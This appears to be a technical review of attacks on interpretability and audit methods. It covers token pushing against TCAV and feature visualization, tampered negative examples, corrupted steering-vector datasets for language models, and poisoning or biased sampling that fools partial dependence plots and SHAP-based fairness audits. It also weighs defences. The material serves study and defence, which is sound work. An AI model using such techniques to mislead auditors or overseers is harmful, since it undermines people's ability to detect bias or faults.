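The table below gives the results for stripes and zebras, with layers ordered from earlier to later in the network. The last column gives the result when the adversary attacked the same layer that TCAV used.

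| Layer | Clean images | Gaussian noise | Token pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| mixed3b | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| mixed4a | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| mixed4b | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

With attacks on other layers included, scores after token pushing ranged from 0.17 to 0.44, compared with 0.61 to 0.67 with noise.

Noise had little effect at three of the four layers, so the adversary's choice of perturbation accounts for most of the fall there. At mixed3b, noise alone lowered the score by 0.28 and the attack lowered it by 0.51, so more than half of the attack's effect at that layer could come from a general sensitivity to noise. The strength of this comparison depends on the amount of noise, since weak noise would make any attack look effective.

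The attack also made the scores less consistent. The margins of error in the table's last column were between 0.05 and 0.10, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 for clean images. One likely reason is that the altered positive examples were closer to the random photographs, so the direction of the CAV depended more on which photographs were in the negative set. A user who repeats TCAV with new negative examples could notice the larger spread, but only if they know the usual spread for a clean set.

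A score of 0.3 or 0.4 doesn't by itself mean that a concept is unimportant, since even random images produce a CAV and a score. Brown and Kvinge describe a t-test against random images for this reason, but their table of zebra results omits scores for random images. The table clearly shows that stripes lost importance, but it is weaker evidence that a user would have dismissed them altogether.

The effect also varied with the class, concept and layer. For the class "green snake", the attack on "scaly" lowered the score only slightly at mixed3b but much more at mixed4a. Such variation would be expected from an attack that ignores the gradient of the class score, but Brown and Kvinge did not test that explanation.

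Brown and Kvinge ran a second set of experiments on ResNet-18, a network with a different design, trained on a dataset of bird photographs called Caltech-UCSD Birds 200. The dataset labels attributes such as bill shape, so they could use bill shapes and the colour red as concepts. The attack significantly changed the scores for the class "Brewer blackbird". These experiments are a weaker test of whether an adversary can hide something important, because Brown and Kvinge paired each attribute with each of 70 bird classes, whether or not the attribute was typical of the species.

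### Making an irrelevant concept look important

In the targeted attack that gives the paper its title, Brown and Kvinge perturbed photographs of corgis, which should be irrelevant to recognising a honeycomb, to push their activations towards the centroid of the texture "honeycombed". They did the same with photographs of dumbbells and images of a bubbly texture. After the attack, TCAV gave all three concepts higher scores for the class "honeycomb" at every layer from mixed3a to mixed4d.

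Someone could use such an attack to discredit a medical classifier by making the scanner's brand seem relevant to a diagnosis, which is the kind of fault people use TCAV to find.

Brown and Kvinge's published plot compares each concept's scores before and after the attack, but does not show the score of "honeycombed" itself. It therefore shows that corgis gained importance, but not whether they came to look as important as the real texture, which is the formal goal of a targeted attack.

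Token pushing also changed the results of relative TCAV, which contrasts a concept with rival concepts. With clean images, stripes were more important to the class "zebra" than dots or zigzags. After an untargeted attack on the striped images, dots were far more important than stripes at all three layers tested. Zigzags were much more important than stripes at mixed4c and slightly more important at mixed4d and mixed4e.

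The change of ranking is probably easier to achieve than reversing a result in ordinary TCAV. In the toy example, a perfect attack with a centroid at (1, 1) left no difference between the positive and negative examples. In relative TCAV, the negative examples are dotted images, so a difference remains between dots and something like an average photograph. If zebra scores respond more to a bold pattern than to an average photograph, dots will rank higher without the adversary having to alter or target the dotted images.

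### Faceted feature visualization

A feature visualization is a picture that strongly activates a chosen neuron. An algorithm usually starts with random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the neuron's activation. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as boats and cats' legs, so a single picture may mix them or show only one.

Goh (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, introduced faceted feature visualization to deal with this. The user supplies positive and negative examples of a concept, and the algorithm looks for a picture that activates the neuron and also fits the concept. Brown and Kvinge write the quantity to maximise as

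a(x) + v · (f(x) ⊙ ∇a(x)),

where a(x) is the activation of the neuron for picture x, ∇a(x) is its gradient and v is the CAV. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The product f(x) ⊙ ∇a(x) estimates how much each activation in the layer contributes to the neuron. Its dot product with v is large when these contributions lie in the direction of the concept. With v for "striped", the algorithm should therefore draw the striped version of whatever the neuron responds to.

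Because v comes from the same kind of linear separator as in TCAV, altering the positive examples should spoil the picture too. In Brown and Kvinge's example, the two pictures of one neuron look striped and dotted when the images are clean, as the user would expect. After the attack, neither seems related to its concept.

For a broader comparison, they drew pictures for every channel in four layers of InceptionV1 and attacked the striped images at mixed3b. They measured the difference between two collections of pictures with a variant of the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of the activations that each collection produces in another network. The distance is smaller when those statistics are more similar.

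| Comparison | Distance |
|---|---|
| Two clean runs with different positive and negative examples | 0.26 |
| Noisy positive examples, against each clean run | 1.21 and 1.14 |
| Attacked positive examples, against each clean run | 1.39 and 1.34 |
| Attacked against noisy positive examples | 0.36 |

The attack changed the pictures about five times as much as an ordinary change of examples did. But Gaussian noise had nearly the same effect, and the pictures from the noisy and the attacked images were almost as close to each other as those from two clean runs. Most of the disturbance therefore doesn't depend on carefully chosen pixel changes, and anyone can produce it without access to a model by adding suitable noise to the concept images.

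Brown and Kvinge conclude from the noise results that concept-based methods are brittle even when nobody attacks them. They expect ordinary differences between the concept images and the training images to cause problems too. For faceted feature visualization, this brittleness is a more important finding than the attack. The TCAV results at mixed3a, mixed4a and mixed4b are better evidence for token pushing, since similar noise had little effect there.

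Schnoor and colleagues replace the hard threshold in the share version of the score with a smooth function. That threshold cannot explain these results, because the magnitude score doesn't have one. Smoothing the score also would not correct a CAV that points in the wrong direction.

### Inspecting the CAV

Kim and colleagues recommended checking whether a CAV represents the intended concept before relying on it. One of their checks uses DeepDream, an algorithm that changes a picture until the activations it produces point strongly along a chosen direction. If the direction is a CAV for "striped", the picture should fill with stripes.

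Brown and Kvinge tried this check on attacked CAVs for three textures: striped, honeycombed and scaly. The untargeted attack was on layer mixed4d, and they drew pictures for CAVs at mixed3b and mixed4b. The pictures still resembled the textures, though with unnatural colours. A user who expected to see stripes would probably have accepted the attacked CAV.

DeepDream still produced stripes at mixed3b and mixed4b, even though the attack had badly damaged the CAVs at both layers. In the TCAV experiments, attacking the striped images at mixed4d lowered the zebra score from 0.90 to 0.30 at mixed3b and from 0.68 to 0.18 at mixed4b. This is evidence against the explanation that the pictures looked normal because the adversary had not attacked those layers directly.

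One possible reason is that an attacked CAV can keep part of its old direction. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, the CAV might still have a component that corresponds to stripes, along with many others that the attack introduced. DeepDream can produce any picture that fits the CAV, so it may easily produce stripes. TCAV measures how the zebra score responds to the whole direction, including the added components. The odd colours might be a sign of those components, but a larger study would be needed to show whether people can use colour to tell attacked CAVs from clean ones.

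Kim and colleagues' other check is to sort images by how well their activations line up with the CAV, using only images that the user did not fit the CAV to. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The toy example suggests that this could work better, provided the user has some striped images that the adversary could not alter. Striped images have activations around (3, 1), and images without stripes have activations around (1, 1). Their cosines with the clean CAV (2, 0) are about 0.95 and 0.71, so the striped images correctly rank higher. With the attacked CAV (−1, 0), the cosines are about −0.95 and −0.71, so the striped images rank lower. A few trusted images would be enough to reveal the problem. Brown and Kvinge report no test of this check. Its results would also be harder to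 interpret if an attack only weakened the concept, because the order of the images might then be unclear.

Checking the linear classifier's accuracy offers only limited protection. With fewer than a hundred examples and thousands of dimensions, a linear classifier can often separate the examples it was fitted to, even if an untargeted attack has moved the positive examples among the random photographs. Testing it on held-out images from the same altered set would only partly solve this problem. In a targeted attack, all the altered corgi images resemble honeycombs to the network, so the classifier can separate them from random photographs very well. Its accuracy would then be high even though the CAV is wrong.

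*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* mentions a different kind of defence, a 2020 proposal called Adversarial CAV. The user adds small adversarial perturbations to the concept images, which makes the resulting vector more stable. This may help if a clean set is disturbed later. It is less clear why it would help someone who received an already altered set, since further perturbations would not restore the images' original activations.

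### Combining CAVs from several layers

*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) combines the CAVs for a concept from many layers into one, mainly to make TCAV scores more consistent across layers. The scores can vary greatly from layer to layer, and the user often has no good reason to prefer one layer. For example, the scores for dots in the class "zebra" had a standard deviation of 0.218 across the layers of GoogleNet.

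To build a Global Concept Activation Vector (GCAV), He and colleagues first compress the CAVs from all layers into lists of numbers of equal length. They train a second network to give similar lists to CAVs of the same concept from different layers, and a third to merge these lists into one global vector. A decoder for each layer then turns the global vector back into a CAV, and the user runs TCAV with it. In the example of dots and zebras, this reduced the standard deviation from 0.218 to 0.019.

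They reasoned that attacking one layer should have less influence on a vector that draws on all layers. To test this, they carried out Brown and Kvinge's targeted attack on images of dots, pushing the images' activations at GoogleNet's mixed5a layer towards those of stripes to make dots look important for zebras. The scores below are shares between 0 and 1, not magnitude scores.

| Score for "dotted" in the class "zebra" | Before attack | After attack |
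|---|---|---|
| TCAV at mixed5a | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| GCAV at mixed5a | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| TCAV, mean over layers | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GCAV, mean over layers | 0.37 | 0.53 |

At the attacked layer, the score rose by 85% with TCAV and by 28% with GCAV. The mean score over all layers rose by 62% with TCAV and by 43% with GCAV, a smaller difference.

He and colleagues report mean clean scores for stripes of 0.78 with TCAV and 0.70 with GCAV. After the attack, dots scored 0.75 with TCAV, almost level with stripes, the concept that the adversary was imitating. With GCAV, dots scored only 0.53, well below stripes but slightly above the clean score of 0.50 for zigzags. GCAV prevented the adversary from making dots look as important as stripes, though dots still moved up the ranking.

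The case study shows that GCAV reduces the effect of an attack on one layer, for one concept and one class. He and colleagues report no attack designed to defeat GCAV. An adversary who knew about the defence could minimise the sum of the distances to the centroids of several layers, and so influence many of the CAVs that GCAV combines. The single-layer attack already raised TCAV's mean over all layers from 0.46 to 0.75, so the adversary may not have to compromise much between layers.

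Training GCAV creates another difficulty because it rewards scores that vary little between layers, which a method can achieve by discarding what is specific to the concept. He et al. observed this when they removed the part of the training that keeps the new CAVs close to the old ones, and all scores collapsed to about 0.5. With that part in place, the scores remained informative, but the method still smooths out disagreements between layers, which might have alerted a user to an attack on one layer.

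As of October 2026, the GCAV case study appears to be the only test of token pushing that another group has published. No group seems to have independently replicated the full set of experiments on TCAV and feature visualization.

### Altering only some of the images

Brown and Kvinge's adversary alters every positive example. Someone who contributes a few images to a shared collection controls only part of the set. The toy example shows how much difference this makes. If the adversary moves k of 40 positive activations by (−3, 0), the mean moves by only k/40 of that distance, and the first coordinate of the CAV is

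2 − 3k/40.

This is negative only if k is greater than 26.7, so the adversary has to move at least 27 images to reverse the CAV.

| Images moved | CAV | TCAV score | Magnitude score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 10 | (1.25, 0) | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| 20 | (0.5, 0) | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| 26 | (0.05, 0) | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| 27 | (−0.025, 0) | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| 40 | (−1, 0) | 0.2 | −0.48 |

The share stays constant up to the 26th image and then changes abruptly, while the magnitude score falls steadily. A real CAV has thousands of coordinates, so the share would usually change before the main coordinate reached zero.

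The number 27 depends on how far each image's activation moves. If the adversary could move activations by (−10, 0), 9 images would be enough. The limit on pixel changes matters because it restricts this distance. An adversary who can insert new images and doesn't mind if they look odd has no such restriction.

The closest experimental evidence comes from language models. Developers can steer a language model by adding a vector to its activations, for example to make it more or less cautious. They commonly compute this steering vector as the mean activation for texts that show a behaviour minus the mean for texts that don't, as for a mean-difference CAV. Steering vectors are meant to change the model's behaviour rather than explain it, but they have the same weakness.

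*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) tests how corrupting part of the example set affects steering. The experiments used three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, six behaviours such as power-seeking, and 800 pairs of texts for each steering vector. Steering mostly still worked when up to 10–20% of the pairs were corrupt. Above that level, the effects could be severe, depending on the type of corruption.

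Replacing examples with random sentences did little harm. Swapping the labels of positive and negative examples made the vector shorter but barely changed its direction. If a fraction p of typical pairs has swapped labels, the clean vector v becomes (1 − 2p)v, so swapping 20% of the labels reduces its length to 60% of the original. In TCAV, swapped labels would lower the magnitude score if the user did not rescale the CAV, but would not change the share-based score.

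The most harmful corruption was coordinated, meaning that the adversary replaced examples with ones for a different behaviour. If w is the vector for that behaviour, the result is

(1 − p)v + pw,

which points in a different direction. A targeted token pushing attack has the same effect when it moves a share p of the positive examples all the way to the centroid of another concept. Anderson and colleagues found that coordinated corruption could weaken the intended behaviour and introduce the other one, particularly when v and w pointed in roughly opposite directions. In some cases, the two larger models did not take up the injected behaviour.

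These adversaries replaced whole examples, which a careful reader might notice. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) showed that small edits to a shared set of texts can also redirect the resulting vector while preserving its advertised effect. Neither paper tests explanations. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published attack that alters positive examples to mislead someone using TCAV on a language model, although TCAV is not limited to images.

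Anderson and colleagues also tested replacing the ordinary mean with an estimate that gives less weight to points far from the centre of the data, a defence that would be easy to apply to a mean-difference CAV. Lee and Valiant's estimator removed most of the effect of random corruption and swapped labels at rates up to about 30%. It also helped against coordinated corruption when the two behaviours pointed in opposite directions. Most of the other estimators they tried performed little better than the ordinary mean, probably because the activations had more dimensions than there were examples and did not follow the bell-shaped distribution that these estimators assume. A typical TCAV user has far fewer examples, with only 40 images.

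An estimator of this kind relies on the clean examples to define the centre. If an adversary moves 30 of 40 positive examples to (0, 1), the 10 clean ones at (3, 1) become the outliers, and the estimator will give them less weight. Anderson and colleagues saw a similar failure when they mixed examples of power-seeking into a set for wealth-seeking, which has a similar vector. The estimator treated the genuine examples as the corrupt ones and moved the vector closer to power-seeking. Brown and Kvinge's adversary alters the whole set, which leaves no clean examples for the estimator to recover, so the user would need trusted images from another source.

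## Choosing or altering negative examples and reference data

Changing the negative examples can change a CAV's direction even when the positive examples are trusted. Similarly, someone who picks the background sample for SHAP can change the SHAP values without changing the model or the input. The negative examples and the background sample are easy to treat as technical details because neither shows what the user is asking about.

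### How a CAV depends on both sets

In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor and colleagues treat the CAV as a random quantity, since a user who collected the examples again would get a slightly different vector. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the mean activations of all images that the user might have drawn as positive and negative examples. The expected value of PatternCAV, the version that subtracts one sample mean from the other, is

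μ₊ − μ₋.

The covariance, which describes how far the CAV scatters around that value, is

Σ₊/n₊ + Σ₋/n₋,

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariances of the activations in the two groups and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of examples.

Suppose the activations have a variance of 1 in every coordinate. With 40 positive and 50 negative examples, each coordinate of the CAV has a variance of 1/40 + 1/50 = 0.045. With 5,000 negative examples, the variance is still about 0.025, because adding random images doesn't reduce the 1/40 from the positive examples. If the positive examples are fixed and only the negative ones vary, the 1/40 term drops out and the variance is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of random negative examples. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* derives roughly this law and confirms it on four kinds of datasets.

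The number of examples affects only the covariance of the concept activation vector (CAV). If an adversary shifts the distribution of the negative examples, the expected CAV shifts too, and drawing more examples from that distribution reduces the variance without correcting the shift.

The formulas also apply to other kinds of CAV, so an adversary who moves the mean of the negative examples affects FastCAV and ridge regression as well as PatternCAV. FastCAV is the vector from the mean of all examples to the mean of the positive ones. With equally many positive and negative examples, it is half of PatternCAV. In the toy example, the overall mean is (2, 1), so FastCAV is (3, 1) − (2, 1) = (1, 0), compared with (2, 0) for PatternCAV. Ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large weights, approaches the direction of PatternCAV when the penalty is strong.

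Classifiers with weaker penalties behave differently. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) compared CAVs with directions measured from pairs of images with and without an artificial concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion. CAVs from classifiers separated the two sets better, but PatternCAV lay closer to the true direction at every convolutional layer of the network they examined. A classifier uses any feature that helps it separate the sets, including features unrelated to the concept, which Pahde and colleagues call distractors. They also found that CAVs from classifiers are sensitive to the random seed and the strength of the penalty, especially with few examples.

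PatternCAV takes the difference between the means of the concept examples and the negative examples, so a distractor cancels only if it is equally common in both sets. An adversary who chooses the negative examples can make the distractor more common in one set, so that the difference includes it.

### The toy example with altered negative examples

If the adversary moves the negative mean in the toy example from (1, 1) to (4, 1), the CAV becomes

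(3, 1) − (4, 1) = (−1, 0).

Moving the positive examples by (−3, 0) gave this same reversed vector, so the TCAV score again falls from 0.8 to 0.2. In general, moving the negative mean by e changes the CAV from v to v − e.

The number of images the adversary must replace depends on how much each replacement changes the activations. The table assumes 50 negative examples, some of which the adversary replaces with images whose first activation is larger by 3 or by 10.

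| Images replaced | CAV, replacements 3 units further out | CAV, replacements 10 units further out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 5 | (1.7, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 10 | (1.4, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 11 | (1.34, 0) | (−0.2, 0) |
| 34 | (−0.04, 0) | (−4.8, 0) |
| 50 | (−1, 0) | (−8, 0) |

At a distance of 3 units, the adversary has to replace 34 of the 50 images to reverse the CAV, but at 10 units, replacing 11 is enough. The larger distance is more plausible for negative examples than for positive ones, because a random image has no expected appearance. The adversary can swap it for any other photograph, and a person looking through the set would have no reason to think the new one is wrong. A positive example such as a striped image has to keep looking striped, which is why token pushing works within a tight limit on pixel changes.

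Researchers don't agree on what counts as a random example. Kim and colleagues suggest random photographs, while some experiments in *Concept activation vectors* contrast the colour blue with images of pure noise. These choices produce different negative means and different CAVs.

Secretly adding striped photographs to the negative set is an obvious but weak attack. If a fraction p of the negative examples are ordinary striped images with activations around (3, 1), the CAV is (2(1 − p), 0), which gets shorter as p grows but never reverses. To reverse it, the adversary needs images with a higher first activation than the positive examples, perhaps close-ups of bold stripes.

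The negative examples can also be biased in a way unrelated to the concept. Suppose the negative mean moves from (1, 1) to (1, 3), as might happen if most of the random photographs showed grass and the second activation responded to grass. The CAV is then (2, −2), which represents "more stripes and less grass". If the second coordinate of all five gradients is −0.5, S(x) rises by 1 for every class image, and the TCAV score rises from 0.8 to 1. A user who checked the negative examples for stripes would not detect this bias, because there are none to find.

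As with altered positive examples, the classifier's accuracy does not reveal the attack. It can even rise, because negative examples that all lie far from the positive ones are easier to separate from them.

### An attack in the hidden layer

Schnoor and colleagues present an attack to show how much the choice of negative examples could matter. Their adversary wants to control the TCAV scores of several classes with one CAV. For each class k, the adversary picks a sign sₖ that the values S(x) should avoid. With sₖ = +1, as many values as possible should be negative, which drives the TCAV score towards 0, and with sₖ = −1 the score should approach 1. The adversary then looks for a vector w that minimises

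the number of cases, over all classes k and all rows x of X⁽ᵏ⁾, in which sₖ (x · w) > 0.

Here X⁽ᵏ⁾ is a table with one row of hidden-layer data per input of class k. A count changes in jumps, which gradient methods can't handle, so Schnoor and colleagues replace it with a sigmoid, which is smooth. They describe the rows of X⁽ᵏ⁾ as activations, but S(x) is a dot product with a gradient, so the rows would have to be gradients for the formula to act on S(x) directly.

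They tried the attack on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. At one layer in the network's third block, they chose two combinations of signs for three classes, and the histograms of S(x) shifted to match each combination.

Schnoor and colleagues call this a worst-case scenario "at the latent space", meaning the space of hidden activations. It is not a ready-made attack on a TCAV user, because the formula contains no negative images and no limit on what they may look like, and the paper shows none. The method's success is also not very surprising, since a layer with thousands of dimensions will often have some direction with the desired slope for most inputs of a few classes, unless the classes have very similar gradients.

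The missing step is to find images that produce this vector. For a CAV that is a difference of means, the negative examples would need a mean of

μ₊ − c·w

for some positive number c. The share ignores the length of the CAV, so any c will do, which gives the adversary a whole line of targets. In the toy example, a CAV along (−1, 0) requires a negative mean at (3 + c, 1), and (3.1, 1) would work as well as (4, 1). The adversary could search a large collection for photographs whose activations average close to the line, or perturb ordinary photographs until they do. Whether real images can get close enough is an open question, because a network may not produce such activations for any natural picture. No published attack on TCAV appears to have carried out this step.

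### Ordinary variation between negative sets

Experiments without an adversary give some idea of how much the negative set matters. In *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) measured how well a CAV retrieves images that contain its concept. Their method, the Adversarial CAV mentioned earlier, is a defence despite its name. It changes every positive and negative example slightly in the direction that raises the score of the class the network already predicts. This tends to push the two sets apart, so the linear classifier can find a boundary with a larger margin. The method also averages the results of ten linear classifiers.

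The experiments used a VGG16 image classifier fine-tuned on 20 ImageNet classes, and each test was repeated with 50 random seeds. The CAV for "fins" should retrieve images of two species of shark, and the CAVs for "tail" and "fur" should retrieve images of two kinds of cat. Recall is the percentage of those images that the CAV retrieves.

| Concept | Ordinary CAV, mean recall | Ordinary CAV, range | Adversarial CAV, mean recall | Adversarial CAV, range |
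|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | 18% | 1–41% | 77% | 66–83% |
| Tail | 52% | 18–86% | 81% | 62–90% |
| Fur | 43% | 20–62% | 56% | 50–66% |

With ordinary CAVs, the standard deviation for "tail" was 20.9 percentage points. Depending on the seed, an analyst could conclude that the layer represents tails well or hardly at all. An adversary who can choose the seed therefore doesn't need to tamper with any images. They can run the analysis 50 times with truly random negative examples and publish the result they like.

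These figures probably overstate the variation in a typical TCAV study. Soni and colleagues used random arrays of numbers as negative examples and a simple classifier whose training also depends on the seed. They measured recall, not the TCAV score. The larger improvement could come from the averaging as much as from the perturbation, since the Adversarial CAV in the table includes both.

A second version of Soni and colleagues' method constructs the negative examples. It starts with random arrays, removes the part of their activations that lies in the subspace spanned by the positive examples, and draws new negative activations from what is left. Mean recall was 80% for "fins" but only 67% for "tail", where it ranged from 27% to 88%. If the user generates the arrays, an adversary would have no negative images to tamper with, but Soni and colleagues did not test the method as a defence.

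### Repeated runs and significance tests

Kim and colleagues usually apply a t-test to about 500 runs, each with fresh negative examples, which protects well against one bad set. If a tampered set lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.2 in one of 500 runs, the mean only falls to 0.799. Repetition also makes it harder to get a desired score by choosing a favourable random seed, as long as the analyst reports all the runs.

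The t-test can mislead when all the sets come from one tampered pool. Suppose the user draws sets of 50 from a large pool in which 30% of the images lie 10 units too far out. On average, a set contains 15 of these images, and about 92% of the sets contain the 11 or more that reverse the CAV. If everything else is as in the toy example, the mean TCAV score is about 0.22. With 500 runs, the t-test strongly rejects a mean of 0.5, and the user reports a significant negative influence that is false and would look even more certain with more runs.

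Results are less uniform when contamination is lower. If 22% of the pool is bad, so that a set contains 11 such images on average, about 56% of runs have a reversed CAV and about 31% still give the correct score of 0.8. The mean of about 0.36 is again significantly below 0.5. A careful user could notice the problem from the two separate peaks in a histogram of the scores, but not from the mean or the p-value.

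Comparing random images with other random images doesn't reveal the tampering either. Users sometimes fit CAVs to two random sets to see what scores arise by chance. If both sets come from the same tampered pool, they have the same expected mean, so the bias cancels and the baseline looks normal even though every CAV for a real concept is wrong.

To check a concept's score, the user needs negative examples from a second, independent source. If the score for stripes is 0.8 with photographs from one source and 0.2 with photographs from the other, the score depends on the choice of negative examples. This doesn't prove that someone tampered with the images, because two collections assembled in good faith can also differ. One might contain mostly animals and the other mostly buildings. The user would then have to decide which comparison fits the question.

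### Reference data in SHAP

SHAP uses its reference data to fill in features that have not yet joined the calculation. For a linear model, the effect of the reference data takes one line. Let feature i have the weight wᵢ. Replacing a reference value zᵢ with the explained value xᵢ changes the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − zᵢ), whichever other features have already joined. The average over the reference data is the SHAP value:

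wᵢ × (xᵢ − mean of feature i in the reference data).

Suppose a linear model gives a feature a weight of 2, and a loan applicant's value for that feature is 5. If the reference data has a mean of 1, the feature's SHAP value is 2 × (5 − 1) = 8. If the mean is 5, the SHAP value is 0. The prediction is the same in both cases, and both SHAP values are correct. The first compares the applicant with a population whose average is 1, and the second compares her with applicants who resemble her. A bank can have honest reasons for the second comparison, but it misleads readers who think she is being compared with everybody.

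Changing how the data are encoded can have a similar effect. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes a vendor who worries that age appears too important in the explanation for a 30-year-old. The vendor keeps the classifier but sorts ages into two groups, "below 50" and "50 and above". The importance of age drops sharply, and the paper shows the same effect for a person in a dataset of American incomes. This may happen because the person no longer counts as unusually young. Everyone below 50 in the reference data now has the same age value, so replacing the person's value with theirs does not change the classifier's output.

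### Altering the data behind partial dependence plots

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. To compute the curve at a value z, the method sets that feature to z in every row of a dataset, runs the model on the altered rows and averages the predictions. The other features keep their original values, so the curve depends on those values too.

If a model multiplies two features, x₁ · x₂, its partial dependence on x₁ at z is z times the mean of x₂. The curve rises when that mean is 0.5, but someone can make it fall by altering the x₂ column until the mean is −0.5, without changing x₁. In a model that adds its features, such as 2x₁ + x₂, the curve is 2z plus the mean of x₂, so altering x₂ moves the whole curve up or down but can't change its slope.

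In *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021) attack partial dependence curves by altering the data used to compute them. In the targeted version, the adversary makes the curve as similar as possible to one they have drawn. In the other version, the "robustness check", they move it as far as possible from the original. Baniecki and colleagues subtract each curve's average height before comparing the two, so that the attack changes the curve's shape instead of just shifting it up or down.

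An adversary can use either of two algorithms to alter the dataset. The first uses gradients and suits neural networks. The second is a genetic algorithm that needs only the model's outputs. It starts with many copies of the dataset, adds random noise to them, swaps columns between copies and keeps the copies whose curves best serve the adversary. It repeats these steps with the copies it kept.

One test dataset covered heart disease and had 13 features, and the explanation was for age. In a robustness check with the genetic algorithm, the mean squared change in the curve, in millionths, was 2 for a linear model, 20 for a random forest, 501 for a neural network and 798 for a decision tree. The low value for the linear model fits the argument above that the curve can change little when features do not interact. For gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, the change grew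 from 1 with 10 trees to 321 with 320 trees. Random forests became slightly more stable with more trees, so size alone does not determine the risk.

The absolute changes are modest. By the paper's definition of distance, 798 millionths corresponds to a typical change of about 0.03 in the predicted probability. This can still turn a gently rising curve into a falling one, and attacks on a support vector machine, another type of classifier, produced both a rising and a falling curve for age. Baniecki and colleagues also altered three features to change the apparent effect of a patient's sex. One altered dataset gave a dependence of about 0.5, which made the model look unbiased, and another gave about 0.7, which made it look biased.

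Baniecki and colleagues describe the changes to the data as small. The average Jensen–Shannon distance between the original and altered features, which is 0 for identical distributions, was between 0.021 and 0.027. If that average covers all 13 features, the two or three that they altered could have shifted much more. The researchers assume that the auditor cannot access the original data, and they did not test whether an auditor could detect the change. They did not alter the categorical features.

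### From altered rows to selected rows

Baniecki and Biecek (2022) extended this kind of attack to SHAP in *Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations (Student Abstract)*. Their algorithm perturbs tabular data and works with any model, and they evaluated it on healthcare and finance tasks. They present it both as a way to test how stable an explanation is and as evidence that an adversary could exploit the instability.

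An auditor who knows something about the original data may notice such perturbations. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) used statistical tests to try to detect the genetic algorithm's changes. The tests soon detected the manipulation on two of the four datasets. They detected it less often on a third dataset, of American incomes, but there the algorithm reduced the attribution of gender by at most about 15%, even after two and a half hours. The algorithm adds noise and swaps values column by column, ignoring the correlations between features, so it can create rows describing people who could not exist, and a model's outputs for such rows are unpredictable.

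In Laberge and colleagues' own attack, the adversary only chooses which genuine rows of data to give an auditor. In their scenario, a company wants to deploy a model that gives lower scores to women than to men, and the auditor has already seen the scores of everyone in the company's dataset. The company replies that the model doesn't use gender and that the gap comes from legitimate features correlated with it. This explanation can be true. In an artificial dataset that Laberge and colleagues built, employers considered only height and muscle mass when hiring for a job that involved heavy lifting, and they hired 73% of the men and 11% of the women.

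To check the claim, the auditor computes SHAP values for a sample of women, using a sample of men as the reference data. The attributions of all features, averaged over both samples, add up to the gap between the two groups' average scores. If gender accounted for a large share of that gap, this would count against the company. For privacy reasons, the company supplies only a few hundred rows, which it chooses itself.

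The company proceeds as follows:

1. It draws the sample of women honestly.
2. For each man in its data, it calculates the average attribution that gender would get if he were the only reference row.
3. It gives each man a sampling weight. The weights make the expected attribution of gender small while keeping the distribution of the men's scores close to the original. A number λ sets the balance between the two aims.
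4. It tries many values of λ, runs the auditor's likely tests on the resulting samples and keeps the most effective setting that the tests flag less than 10% of the time.

The second step makes the problem manageable because the attribution for a large sample is approximately the weighted average of the attributions for single rows. The company computes those once and then only has to find the weights. The third step measures closeness with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution of scores into the other.

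An invented example with four men shows why the scores need not give the selection away.

| Man | Model's score | Attribution of gender with him as reference |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| B | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.0 |

With all four men as reference data, the attribution of gender is −0.2. With only B and D, it is −0.05, which is 75% smaller in magnitude. In both cases, half of the scores are 0.9 and half are 0.5, so a test that compares only the scores finds no difference.

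This attack relies on interactions between features, as does bending a partial dependence curve. The attributions in the last column can differ only if the effect of gender on the score depends on a person's other features. If the model added a fixed amount for men, every man used as a reference would give the same attribution, so the company could not change the attribution by choosing among them. The earlier linear example allowed a change because the reference rows could have different values of the explained feature, whereas here all the reference rows are men.

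Laberge and colleagues report 46 attacks with samples of 200 rows, on neural networks, random forests and boosted trees. The sensitive feature was race in criminal records from Florida, gender in income data, age in a bank's marketing data and the proportion of white residents in data on crime in American communities. The median reduction in its attribution was about 90% for the criminal records and the marketing data and about 50% for the other two. In one example from the income data, gender went from having the most negative attribution to the sixth most negative. Drawing random samples for the same length of time and keeping the best one reduced the attribution less, because the attributions for random samples of this size cluster around the true value.

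### What an auditor can check

The auditor in this study checked each sample with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions of scores, and a Wald test, which compares their averages. The procedure raised a false alarm at most 5% of the time with honest samples, as intended, but it consistently failed to detect the attacks.

This is strong evidence against those two tests, but the company had tuned its samples to pass them. The auditor compared only scores, although the company had also supplied the other features of the selected rows. Someone who knew the distribution of ages or occupations among all the men could compare it with the sample's. The company could respond by adding those features to its distance, which would leave it fewer ways to reduce the attribution. Laberge and colleagues did not test how much of the effect would then remain.

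A more direct remedy is for the auditor to choose the rows. In the scenario, the auditor already has a list of everyone's scores, so they could pick 200 entries at random and request the matching records. The company could still substitute a different man with the same score, unless it had committed to the full dataset beforehand, for example by depositing an encrypted copy.

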